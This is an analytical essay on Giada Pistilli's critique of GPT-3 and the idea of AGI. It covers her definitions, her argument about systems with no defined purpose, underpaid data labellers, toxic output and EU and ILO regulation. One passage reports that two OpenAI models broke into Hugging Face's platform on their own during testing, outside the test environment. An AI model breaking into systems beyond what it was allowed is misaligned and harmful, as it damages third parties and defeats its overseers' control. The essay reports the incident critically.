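# Giada Pistilli's "What lies behind AGI" and its critique of large language models

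## The essay, its author and what it means by AGI

*What lies behind AGI* (2022) is an essay by the philosopher Giada Pistilli on the moral problems of large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. It appeared in the first issue of the journal *Éthique et Numérique*, on pages 59 to 68. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is a disputed name for AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks, often measured against human ability. Pistilli reasons as a moral philosopher about one product, OpenAI's GPT-3. She ran no experiments and relies on other people's studies for her facts about training data, labour and offensive output.

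### GPT-3 and the all-purpose text box

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns, from a very large amount of text, to predict which word is likely to come next. Given the opening of a passage, it assigns a probability to each word it might add (strictly, to each fragment of a word), picks one, attaches it to the text and starts again from the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of all these small steps:

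$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Engineers call such a model autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input. The choice of each word usually involves some chance, so the same opening can lead to different continuations, and changing the opening can alter everything after it. Pistilli relies on this later when she argues that nobody can fully control what GPT-3 writes.

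OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and sold access through an API, which let customers' software send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. OpenAI said that most AI systems had a single use, whereas GPT-3 offered a "general-purpose" interface, "text in, text out", which users could try on "virtually any English language task". Pistilli quotes this description and builds her case on it. The user types a request, known as the prompt, in ordinary language and needs almost no computer skills. Pistilli's examples include a chat assistant, a question-answering service, summaries simple enough for a second-grader and the sorting of lists into categories. She calls these different GPT-3 "models", which is a little misleading, because they were ready-made prompts that could all use one underlying model. GPT-3 was general-purpose because the user's wording set the task.

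Pistilli says she chose GPT-3 because she had gained access to its API the year before and had studied it since. She adds that she does not want to "sling mud" at OpenAI in particular.

### Pistilli's route to the subject

In 2017, Pistilli proposed a master's dissertation on the ethics of AI at the Sorbonne. Her philosophy teacher called it a non-subject, but she made it her career (Gastineau, 2024, *Giada Pistilli, vigie de l'IA*). Her résumé dates her doctorate on the ethics of conversational AI from November 2019 to March 2024, at Sorbonne Université and the CNRS, France's national research organisation. For the first half of it, she also worked as a research engineer at Les Petits Bots, where she led a team drawing up ethical recommendations for the chatbots of French local governments. Such chatbots have a narrow purpose, and working on them may partly explain her later preference for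 systems with a stated task.

In 2021 Pistilli joined BigScience, an open project of over a thousand researchers who were building a multilingual language model, and led the drafting of its ethical charter. People from Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, also worked on the project. She recalls in The Good Robot's interview *Good corporations, AI ethics and value pluralism with Giada Pistilli* that they asked her about a job about six months after the charter. She joined the company as Principal Ethicist in May 2022. After nearly four years she moved to the science team of Mistral AI, the French model developer, where she works on model behaviour and on how models handle different cultures and languages.

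The essay's author line lists only Sorbonne Université and the CNRS as Pistilli's affiliations. She describes the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's October 2021 testimony as recent, so she probably wrote the essay around the end of that year, some months before she joined Hugging Face. She wrote it as a doctoral student, and it is not a statement of Hugging Face policy, though she already knew some of the company's staff through BigScience.

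### Searle, Legg, Goertzel and a definition of her own

Pistilli begins her account of AGI with the American philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions, and he matches shapes as the rules direct and passes out answers that a native speaker would accept, all without understanding the Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running a program does no more than he does in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

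In Pistilli's retelling of Searle's Chinese room, an AI with a store of Chinese sentences occupies the room, and a native speaker walks in and talks to it. Like Searle, she concludes that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, meaning that handling symbols by their form does not amount to grasping what they mean. But Searle's argument depends on having a man in the room, because readers can put themselves in his place and tell that he understands no Chinese. Whether an AI in his place understands is the question in dispute, and the retelling assumes the answer. Pistilli also presents Searle as asking whether a machine can think. He never denied that one could, since he considered human beings to be machines that think. He rejected the idea that a program alone is enough for thinking.

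Little in the rest of the essay depends on the claim that LLMs lack understanding, and none of Pistilli's three concerns requires it. A labeller on poverty wages, for example, is no better off if the model understands what it says. The Searle passage mainly introduces the older term "strong AI". Pistilli observes that "AGI" has replaced it and that the two terms mean different things, but she doesn't explain the difference. Strong AI is a thesis about minds, while most definitions of AGI concern the range of things a system can do, and a system could in principle have that range without having a mind.

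She then turns to Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, whom she introduces as a machine learning engineer. Legg describes AGI as systems that "aim to be quite general", for example as general as human intelligence. Pistilli replies that this looks like a philosophical position rather than an engineering argument. She has a point, because an engineer can't measure generality without knowing which tasks count, what level of performance is required and which humans are the comparison. The quotation is also a single loose sentence with no entry in her reference list, so a reader cannot tell from the essay whether Legg said anything more exact alongside it.

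The definition Pistilli finds more useful comes from a 2007 book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, early promoters of the term AGI. They describe research that treats intelligence as a "general-purpose capability" that extends beyond any small set of problems or fields and includes the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. Pistilli links this definition to GPT-3 through the term "general-purpose", which OpenAI also uses in its advertising, and she heads this part of the essay with the hybrid phrase *Artificial "General-purpose" Intelligence*.

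The connection is weaker than the shared word "general" suggests. Goertzel and Pennachin mean a capacity to cope with new kinds of problems, whereas OpenAI was describing an interface that would take any English text and might do something useful with it. A search box also accepts any English text without being generally intelligent. GPT-3 could do far more than a search box, but the evidence for that has to come from what it did, not from the product's label.

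Pistilli leaves human intelligence to other disciplines. Her working definition of AGI is AI systems "increasingly specialized in precise tasks", above all in processing natural language, whose capabilities developers then try to multiply exponentially by scaling them up. Read literally, this is close to the opposite of Goertzel and Pennachin's definition. It also conflicts with her later argument that AGI has no precise goal. AGI as she defines it would already be specialised, yet one of her remedies is to turn it into "narrow AI", meaning systems built for specific capabilities in a specific context.

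On a charitable reading, "AGI" in the essay means roughly "a general-purpose LLM, and whatever its makers hope to scale it into". Language is one skill, but people use it for an enormous number of things, so a system that specialises in it and keeps growing will pick up uses that nobody listed in advance. This reading strengthens the argument against the objection that GPT-3 fell far short of human ability, because Pistilli's worries concern open-endedness and would apply even to a fairly stupid system that people could put to any use. However, it also means that the essay has less to do with AGI, as most people use the term, than its title suggests.

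### Marketing, research and a contract

Pistilli's first claim about the term "AGI" is that it is "trapped and disputed" between marketing and research. Her only evidence is the definitions themselves. Plenty more has emerged since 2022, some of it from a source she did not mention.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition captures generality only through the variety of paid jobs, and it leaves open which work counts and what "most" means. From 2019, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording over the years. By Willison's account, the news site The Information reported in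 December 2024 that an agreement from the previous year set a financial threshold, under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. Under that threshold, whether a system counted as AGI would depend on how much profit it could generate rather than how intelligent it was.

Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might do so early. Under a new agreement that month, announced by OpenAI (2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. The panel's confirmation would also end the payments OpenAI made to Microsoft out of its revenue. The companies amended the deal again in April 2026, and OpenAI (2026) now describes the payments as running through 2030,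 up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison takes this to be the end of the clause, which seems right, though OpenAI does not say so outright. The two companies had strong reasons to define AGI, and they tried a profit figure and then a panel before agreeing on a fixed date and a cap.

Pistilli's claim about marketing has held up well. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. One was ARC-AGI-3, in which a system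 has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. So even with a definite test, people still have to decide how much surrounding software counts as part of the system.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, has been more specific than Huang or Brockman. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that their company, now Google DeepMind, opened an institute in September 2026 to debate what should follow AGI, which the company considers close. Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. This is much the same human yardstick as in the line of Legg's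 that Pistilli criticised. But Hassabis also proposes an "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and check whether it can derive general relativity. Engineers could attempt this test, so it partly answers Pistilli's complaint. However, it would measure depth in only one science, and a system that passed might still be very poor at much else that humans do.

In the research literature, the closest match to Pistilli's complaint is a position paper by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025). *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that the shared word creates an "illusion of consensus" about goals on which researchers disagree. It singles out OpenAI's economic definition for reducing scientific and social questions to economic ones. Two of its sixteen authors worked at Hugging Face, so its criticism is not wholly independent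 of Pistilli's. While Pistilli opens by saying that the term "deserves to be defined", the paper declines to define it, arguing that people disagree about AGI because they want different things from AI and that a tidier definition would hide this.

Pistilli was early in recognizing that the meaning of "AGI" is disputed. She pairs marketing with research but leaves out contracts, where for several years the term's meaning helped decide who owned what.

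### Three concerns, in two versions

Pistilli sets out three ethical concerns about general-purpose LLMs. The first is that their capabilities are open-ended, which makes them hard to control and, she argues, hard to judge morally at all. The second is social justice, because developers depend on crowdworkers, who do small tasks online, often for very low pay and without legal protection. The third is language, which includes both the difficulty of controlling what a model writes and the dominance of English, which she fears will spread a "monoculture" of American values.

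On 2 June 2022 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published Pistilli's own summary of the essay. She had started at Hugging Face by then, but still signed as a doctoral candidate. In places she goes further in the summary than in the essay. In the essay she calls for limits on capabilities to be set in advance; in the summary she says these limits are meant to keep AGI from becoming "a danger to society", a phrase that does not appear in the essay. She also suggests in the essay that making AGI narrower "might help", while in the summary she writes that a truly "universal" AGI does not look desirable and recommends many smaller systems adapted to their contexts.

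Elsewhere the summary is milder than the essay. It describes capabilities as "often open-ended", where the essay says they could be "infinite", and it says that training on English "can lead to" the risk of monoculture, which the essay calls "indisputable". In the essay, Pistilli writes that further automation can only be desirable once safeguards exist. The summary says it is "generally agreed" that automation would be desirable after safeguards, which changes the meaning by presenting her own condition as a consensus, for which she gives no source.

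## Whether a system without a defined purpose can be judged morally

The first of the three concerns carries most of the philosophical weight. Pistilli makes part of the case in her list of concerns and part in her proposed solutions. Put in order, the steps are:

1. To judge an artefact morally, one must know and define its goals.
2. A general-purpose language model has no precise goal, only a broad range of capabilities.
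3. That range can grow as people use the model, and nobody knows its full extent.
4. So nobody can work out the model's risks and consequences well enough to judge it.
5. "I do it because I can" is not a reason in ethics, so a developer who cannot name a purpose has not justified building the model.

Pistilli states the fourth step in a weaker and a stronger form. She writes that judging such an artefact "isn't easy", and later that working out its risks could be "impossible" if its capabilities are infinite. The weaker claim is true of most complicated things. The stronger claim goes too far, because if nobody can judge a system, nobody can condemn it either. In the same essay, Pistilli also criticises GPT-3 on moral grounds over the pay of data workers and the dominance of English, and neither complaint depends on what GPT-3 is for. The first premise therefore can't be right as she words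 it, because only some moral judgements depend on a system's purpose.

"Infinite" is also too strong. GPT-3 could read 2,048 word fragments at a time, from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the number of possible prompts was finite, though it has more than 9,000 digits. A device with a huge number of possible inputs can still be easy to assess. An eight-digit pocket calculator can multiply about 10<sup>16</sup> pairs of numbers, and testers can trust it after checking a few because one known rule covers the rest. Testers had no such rule for GPT-3, so success on a thousand prompts was some evidence, but not a guarantee, that it would succeed on the next one.

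The fifth step concerns the developer's reasons rather than the assessor's knowledge, so it could hold even if the others failed. The step is too strict for research. When Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, people joked that it was a solution looking for a problem, and curiosity seems a good enough reason for an experiment. Curiosity is a much weaker reason for selling the result, because selling it exposes strangers to risks they did not choose. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 when Pistilli wrote, so her demand for a justification was reasonable.

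Pistilli proposes that developers clearly define "the" purpose of a model and set well-structured limits on its capabilities in advance. She does not say what form the limits would take or who would check them.

### Purpose, capabilities and uses

Pistilli treats three problems as one: the developer has stated no purpose, nobody knows everything the model can do, and people can use it however they like. GPT-3 had all three, but they can occur separately. A new drug has a stated purpose but may have unknown effects. A kitchen knife has a stated purpose and no hidden abilities, but its owner can still use it however they like.

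A developer can fix the lack of a purpose only by choosing one and publishing it. This would open the developer's reasons to criticism, but it would not change the model. If OpenAI had announced that GPT-3 was for translation only, GPT-3 would still have written fake product reviews.

Unknown capabilities need testing, but the kind of testing depends on why they are unknown. Pistilli takes up the AI researcher Nils Nilsson's picture of AGI as a machine that learns on its own, and asks what limits would apply to its learning. GPT-3 did not learn this way, since its training ended before release and its internal settings stayed the same while people used it. People learned more about what it could do, and more exploration before release would have revealed some of this sooner. A system that keeps learning needs repeated tests, because earlier results may no longer hold.

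A model with unlimited uses calls for control over access, even when everyone knows what it can do. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can set terms, watch for abuse and turn customers away.

"Limits set in advance" could mean limits on what the model can do or on what people may do with it. The first kind is hard to build. Models learn to translate and summarise through next-word training, without anyone choosing those abilities. Developers can leave material out of the training data, but this also removes material with legitimate uses, since the same chemistry text can help a student or a poisoner. They can also train the finished model to refuse some requests, but anyone who gets round the refusal can usually still use the ability. The easiest option is to build a narrow product, such as a website that only translates documents, though the model behind it remains general.

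### A hospital that needs a translator

Suppose a hospital buys a model made only for translating English into Portuguese, so that it can give Portuguese-speaking patients their discharge instructions. An assessor knows that nurses and patients will rely on it. She can define success by having a bilingual pharmacist count the errors in 500 translated leaflets, with a wrong dose counting far more than a clumsy phrase. She can foresee some misuse, since doctors might try the model on consent forms, which nobody tested, or busy staff might stop checking its work. She can then judge the model, perhaps as acceptable for leaflets if a person checks every dose.

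If the hospital uses GPT-3 instead, with a fixed prompt that asks for a translation, the assessor can ask the same questions and use the same 500 leaflets. She also needs to test whether GPT-3 answers questions printed in the leaflets instead of translating them, or adds plausible advice of its own. She should run each leaflet several times, because GPT-3 chooses its words partly at random. She can still assess GPT-3 despite its lack of a defined purpose, because the hospital has given it one.

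She would have more difficulty if OpenAI asked her to assess GPT-3 itself, before anyone knew who would buy it. Anyone could be a user, and possible misuse ranges from spam to cheating on homework. She would learn little from good results on leaflets about how well the model summarizes court judgments. Without a defined purpose, she cannot give the single overall verdict that a developer would want before deciding whether to release the model. Customers must then assess each use themselves, and many of them have no expert, such as a pharmacist, to do it.

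Pistilli later moved closer to this position. In 2023 she told The Good Robot that good AI "needs to be linked to a good use". Her example was also a translation model, whose developer should show people how and when to use it and state its limits and intended uses. She wanted separate ethical analyses of a system's development and deployment, and said that a focus on training data can make people forget what the technology is for. Linking a system to good uses is a weaker requirement than giving it a single purpose. A model card, which is published with a model, states its intended uses, limits and test results. A developer could use one to list twenty good uses of a general model, with evidence for each, but any use not on the list would remain a problem.

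### Knives, printing presses and computers

Older artefacts are a fair test of the premise that moral judgement requires a known goal. We know that a knife is for cutting, but that tells us little about whether it is good to have one in a room, which depends on who is holding it. The law mostly regulates who may buy a knife and where they may carry it.

A printing press has a clear goal, which is to make many copies of a page. Nobody in the 1450s could have worked out from this goal that presses would help spread the Reformation. Governments that wanted to control the effects licensed printers and banned books. Knowing the goal did not let people calculate the consequences, so a known goal is not sufficient for the kind of assessment Pistilli wants, whether or not it is necessary.

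The general-purpose computer is the hardest case for Pistilli's argument, since it is built to run any program someone writes. People judge computers morally, for instance over the mining of their metals or the working conditions in the factories, and they judge the programs separately. It would be odd to say that no one could judge a computer morally until its makers had named a purpose.

Pistilli could reply that a computer does nothing until a programmer gives it a definite job, usually in code that others can inspect, whereas GPT-3 needs only a sentence from someone with almost no computer skills. The difference is real, since a program fixes a purpose in a form that people can test before they use it, and a casual prompt often doesn't. But it is a better argument for supervising language models more closely than for the first premise.

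Pistilli needs a purpose specific enough to separate success from failure and to identify the people affected. "Answering requests in text" is a purpose, and OpenAI offered something close to it, but it is too broad to meet that standard. Even "translation" is too vague, since translating a ransom note affects different people than translating a bedtime story.

### Judging by uses, effects and origins

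A critic can say that an artefact with many purposes can still be judged by its foreseeable uses, its effects once in use, and how its makers produced it. Pistilli herself uses all three criteria. Her list of malicious uses, for example, includes spam, fake news and fake social network accounts, which she could foresee without knowing what GPT-3 was for.

Even uses that nobody foresaw can enter the calculation. I. J. Good, crediting Alan Turing, published a rule in 1953 for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed:

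$$P(\text{next use is of a new kind})\approx\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of uses observed}}$$

If an assessor sorts 10,000 requests into kinds and finds 200 kinds with only one example each, then about 2% of future requests will be of a kind she has not seen, provided that people's habits stay the same. She can therefore know a great deal about the likely uses of a system even if the list of possible uses is endless. The method's weakness is that a small share of requests could account for a large share of the damage, and people who plan harm will try to stay out of the sample.

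Pistilli's best reply is that approving a system requires more knowledge than condemning it. One serious wrong, such as abusive working conditions, may be enough to condemn part of what a developer has done, even if the assessor knows nothing about the system's purpose. To approve the system as a whole, the assessor must know that no harm she has left out is bad enough to outweigh the benefits. A narrow purpose leaves fewer harms to consider. The first premise would then be that to approve an artefact as a whole, one must know what it is for or have some other way to limit the harm it can do.

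That version is much more plausible, and it fits with Pistilli's confident criticism of the labour and the language. Under that version, a developer could also limit the harm without naming a purpose. People rarely approve a technology as a whole. They accept electricity provisionally, for example, with fuses and inspectors, and change the rules after accidents.

### Others who want defined goals

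Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) later made a similar argument in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They hold that any conception of AGI depends on an answer to what is worth building, by whom and for what purposes. This is partly because "intelligent" is both a description and a form of praise, so anyone who defines it has already decided which behaviour is desirable. Generality, likewise, is valuable only if one wants what it makes possible. Their argument conflicts slightly with Pistilli's second premise, because it implies that a "general" system does reflect somebody's priorities. For them, the trouble is that its makers present a choice about values as a technical matter.

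The 2025 position paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, whose Hugging Face authors are Avijit Ghosh and Margaret Mitchell, names six traps in setting research goals. The closest to Pistilli's argument is "Generality Debt", in which researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off engineering or social decisions that someone will have to make later, when it is harder to do so. The hospital left to do its own testing has to deal with decisions put off in this way. "Goal Lottery", in which incentives or luck lead people to adopt goals that lack merit, resembles her complaint about building things because one can. Like Pistilli, the paper recommends highly specific goals, but it recommends having many of them. Pistilli asks for "the" purpose of a model, while the paper is about the aims of a whole research field.

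Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make the argument in engineering terms. According to Jaiswal's summary of their 2024 paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they call systems that aim to do everything "unscoped and thus unsafe", because nobody can design appropriate tests of what such systems should and should not do. Their abstract, as quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, says that people can evaluate systems for specific applications by standard engineering principles. An engineer who tests a bridge, for example, knows what load it has to carry. This argument is clearer than Pistilli's because it identifies the missing information as the conditions under which the system has to work. Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement, a much more contentious claim, but the point about testing doesn't depend on it.

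Pistilli's argument overreaches in one respect, because although testers can't show that a system without a defined purpose is safe for everything, they can show that it is unsafe for something, or good enough for a particular job. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) make the more modest claim that domain-specific systems are easier to explain, monitor and regulate because their scope and criteria for success are limited. That seems right, and it allows for general systems that people supervise at greater expense.

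*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) seems to support Pistilli's critique, but its argument is about performance. It relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. It also appeals to the limits of energy, since a system that spreads a finite supply over endlessly many tasks has almost none for each. It concludes that an AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. The theorem supports this conclusion less than it appears to, because real tasks often have a lot in common, and practice at one can help with another. The paper allows for this and states that none of its argument makes generality "bad".

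Goldfeder and colleagues instead want a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks beyond those. Such a system would be even more open-ended than GPT-3. They agree with Pistilli that nobody can list and test every skill, but their response, measuring how fast a system learns new ones, would do little to reassure her.

Neither of the papers led by Blili-Hamelin cites Pistilli, nor do Goldfeder and colleagues. Mitchell was Pistilli's colleague at Hugging Face, so informal influence is possible, but the resemblance is not evidence that Pistilli's essay shaped the later work.

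### Regulation without a single purpose

The European Union regulates general-purpose models without requiring each to have a purpose. Its AI Act defines them as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different products. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists providers' main duties as documenting their models, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

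These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission can demand documents and order changes. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

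The Act's rules on "high-risk" systems mostly depend on what a system is for, such as sorting job applicants. These rules are the closest to Pistilli's approach, and the EU has postponed them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. So in December 2026 the EU can enforce its rules on models without a single purpose, but much of its purpose-based regulation does not yet apply. Some limits set in advance do apply, including a ban since 2 December on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent.

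Developers have meanwhile turned to testing for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tests its models before release, uses a network of outside testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, and publishes the results in reports called system cards. These tests do not require a model to have a defined purpose. Testers can check whether it could help someone break into a computer network without knowing what its buyers want it for, and the answer helps to limit the harm it could do. But testers can miss dangerous capabilities, and the tests carry risks of their own. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's platform on their own, outside the test environment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. After this, Pistilli's third premise, that nobody knows everything a general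 model can do, looks stronger than it did in 2022.

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version relies on general values, such as honesty and avoiding harm, that apply whatever the model is used for. Hospitals similarly hold nurses to standards of conduct that apply to tasks nobody listed beforehand. An assessor can check whether a model is honest across many unrelated uses, so the Model Spec makes some moral assessment possible even for a model with no single purpose.

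Publishing a model's values does less to address Pistilli's fifth step, because those values describe how the model should behave but not what it is for. Publishing them also doesn't show that any model behaves according to them.

General-purpose models have become very capable since Pistilli wrote, and more than a billion people now use AI. This counts against the idea that a system needs one defined purpose to do any good. Developers can also give a better reason for building these models than "because we can", by pointing to the benefits people receive. This does not show that the benefits outweigh the harms, or that OpenAI had an adequate reason in 2020, when it could not have known how things would turn out. Wide use also means that rare failures happen often. If a billion people each made one request a day and one in a million led to serious harm, there would be a thousand such cases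 every day.

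## The harms of data work, uncontrolled text and the dominance of English

Pistilli's other two concerns, social justice and language, are about how OpenAI made GPT-3 and what it writes. Her evidence on both is uneven.

### Labelled photographs and unlabelled text

Pistilli argues that crowdwork, which she says developers often use to train large models, perpetuates wage inequality and does not guarantee good data. She quotes a 2021 paper by Trystan Goetze and Darren Abramson, who write that crowdworkers earn extremely little, lack benefits, overtime pay and union protection, and often stay because they can find no suitable work nearby. She also cites the sociologist Antonio Casilli's research on "click workers" and Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI*, from which she takes her only example of a dataset.

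That example is ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs. Its creators paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to identify what the photographs showed, and engineers used the labels to train programs that recognise objects. GPT-3 did not need such labels because it was trained to predict the next word in a text, and the training program could check each guess against the word that was actually there. About 60% of GPT-3's training data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, according to *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022), a study Pistilli co-wrote. The rest came from other web pages, books and Wikipedia. The people who wrote this material therefore did most of the human labour in it, and they may have a grievance, but not the one Pistilli describes.

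Goetze and Abramson's paper is closer to Pistilli's subject, but it deals largely with "challenge" datasets, which are collections of test problems that crowdworkers write for language models. Developers use these mainly to measure a model. Pistilli's sources show that the AI industry relied on badly paid people, but not that GPT-3's original training did.

### Paid ratings and the Kenyan labellers

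Her claim soon became much more accurate. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained further with human feedback, the default for its customers. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to give each answer a score *r* that predicted their preferences:

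$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is about 88%. OpenAI then adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This result gave developers a strong commercial reason to buy human judgements. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT later that year.

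Ratings also make Pistilli's point about data quality more important, since the scoring model extends a few dozen people's judgements to a huge number of answers they never saw. But quality is a separate matter from pay, because badly paid people can do careful work, and a developer can check quality by giving several people the same item and comparing their ratings.

The best-known evidence on pay is a January 2023 report in Time by the journalist Billy Perrigo on workers in Kenya. From November 2021, around the time Pistilli was writing, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to the outsourcing company Sama, whose employees read and labelled them. The passages included descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, a rate that Sama said also had to cover its other costs.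 The four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

Perrigo's findings support Pistilli's broad complaint better than anything in her essay. But Sama's labellers were employees, not the crowdworkers she describes, who pick up tasks online, so a law that made every crowdworker an employee would not have solved their problem. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, and Perrigo gave the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi as $1.52 an hour.

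### New rules on platform work

Pistilli called on national and international institutions to give these "data labeler-proletarians" a clear legal framework. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted the first global treaty on work through digital platforms. The treaty covers online data labelling and content moderation as well as taxi rides and deliveries. Members voted 406 to 8 in favour, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The United States voted against and Britain abstained.

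Some protections in the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would help the people Pistilli describes. Governments must protect platform workers' right to organise and ensure that they receive any pay due to them on time and in full. Workers can also ask for a review when an automated decision stops their pay or closes their account. The treaty is weaker on low pay. It guarantees the minimum wage, where there is one, only to workers in an employment relationship, and merely calls on governments to consider extending this to the self-employed. But it requires governments to classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they actually work and are paid, which should make it harder for platforms to label their employees as freelancers.

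The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force twelve months after two countries have done so, which can't be before June 2027. Each country is then responsible for the platforms and workers in its own territory. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026), a summary by the EU's agency for research on work, says platforms cannot bypass the rules by operating across borders. This seems too optimistic, since a platform could still send its labelling to a country that has not ratified the treaty.

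The European Union also has a directive on platform work, but it applies only to work done inside the EU, so it doesn't protect a labeller in Nairobi even if the client is in Paris. It covers remote micro-tasks done within the EU, as Mondaq's *The EU Platform Work Directive* explains. It gives workers a right to have a human review significant automated decisions and requires measures to help establish who is really an employee, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and only four of the 27 did so in time, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.

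Pistilli's request has not led to a binding global standard so far, though governments have gone further since she made it. The campaign for these rules was mostly about drivers and couriers, and there is no sign that her essay influenced it.

### Why GPT-3 could always write something harmful

OpenAI wanted the Kenyan labels for a detector of toxic text. GPT-3 already had a content filter, which sorted its output into safe, "sensitive" (politics, religion or a protected group, for example) and "unsafe" (profane, discriminatory or hateful). Pistilli calls the filter inaccurate but gives no error rate. She mainly argues that GPT-3 picks its words by probability, so there is always a chance that even a harmless prompt will lead to a toxic reply.

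The mathematics largely supports her. At each step the model gives every fragment *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature *T* controls how often the software picks less likely fragments. Since an exponential is never zero, every fragment has some chance of being picked, and so does every possible sentence, including the worst ones. A user can change this by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software pick the most likely fragment each time, or by excluding the unlikely ones. Pistilli is therefore wrong that GPT-3 will "always" be able to vary its answers. But even a fixed answer may be harmful, and nobody can check the answers to every prompt in advance.

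This part of her argument has little to do with GPT-3's lack of a defined purpose, because a model that only translates leaflets can also produce a terrible word if it samples in this way. A narrow purpose makes harmful replies easier to spot, and perhaps rarer, but doesn't rule them out.

A filter is also a statistical model and makes errors of its own. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 replies are harmful and that a filter catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless replies, it raises 495 false alarms, and only about 15% of its warnings are correct. A less strict filter would raise fewer false alarms but let more harmful replies through. OpenAI chose caution and told customers to expect many false alarms. The "sensitive" category had a further problem, since even a harmless summary of a civil rights speech has to mention race and politics. A filter that reads only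 the text also cannot distinguish text meant for a historian from text meant for someone planning to harass a neighbour.

In this invented case, ten harmful replies in 10,000 get past the filter, a rate of 0.1%. If each reply carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one harmful reply among *n* is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For 1,000 replies this is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. To bring it below 1%, the developer would have to cut the rate to about one in 100,000. Real risks are not spread this evenly. Most users may never see a harmful reply, while people who ask about certain subjects see them often.

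GPT-3's actual rates of harmful output were high. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Samuel Gehman and colleagues had it continue sentences from the web 25 times each and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. For about half of the non-toxic openings, at least one continuation was toxic. If all the openings had carried equal risk, this would mean a rate of nearly 3% per reply. Johnson and colleagues cite another test, in which GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence in 66% of 100 runs, compared with about 15% for Christians. A result that common comes from a prejudice the model learned from its training data rather than from chance, and this is a more serious fault than the small risk that comes with any sampling.

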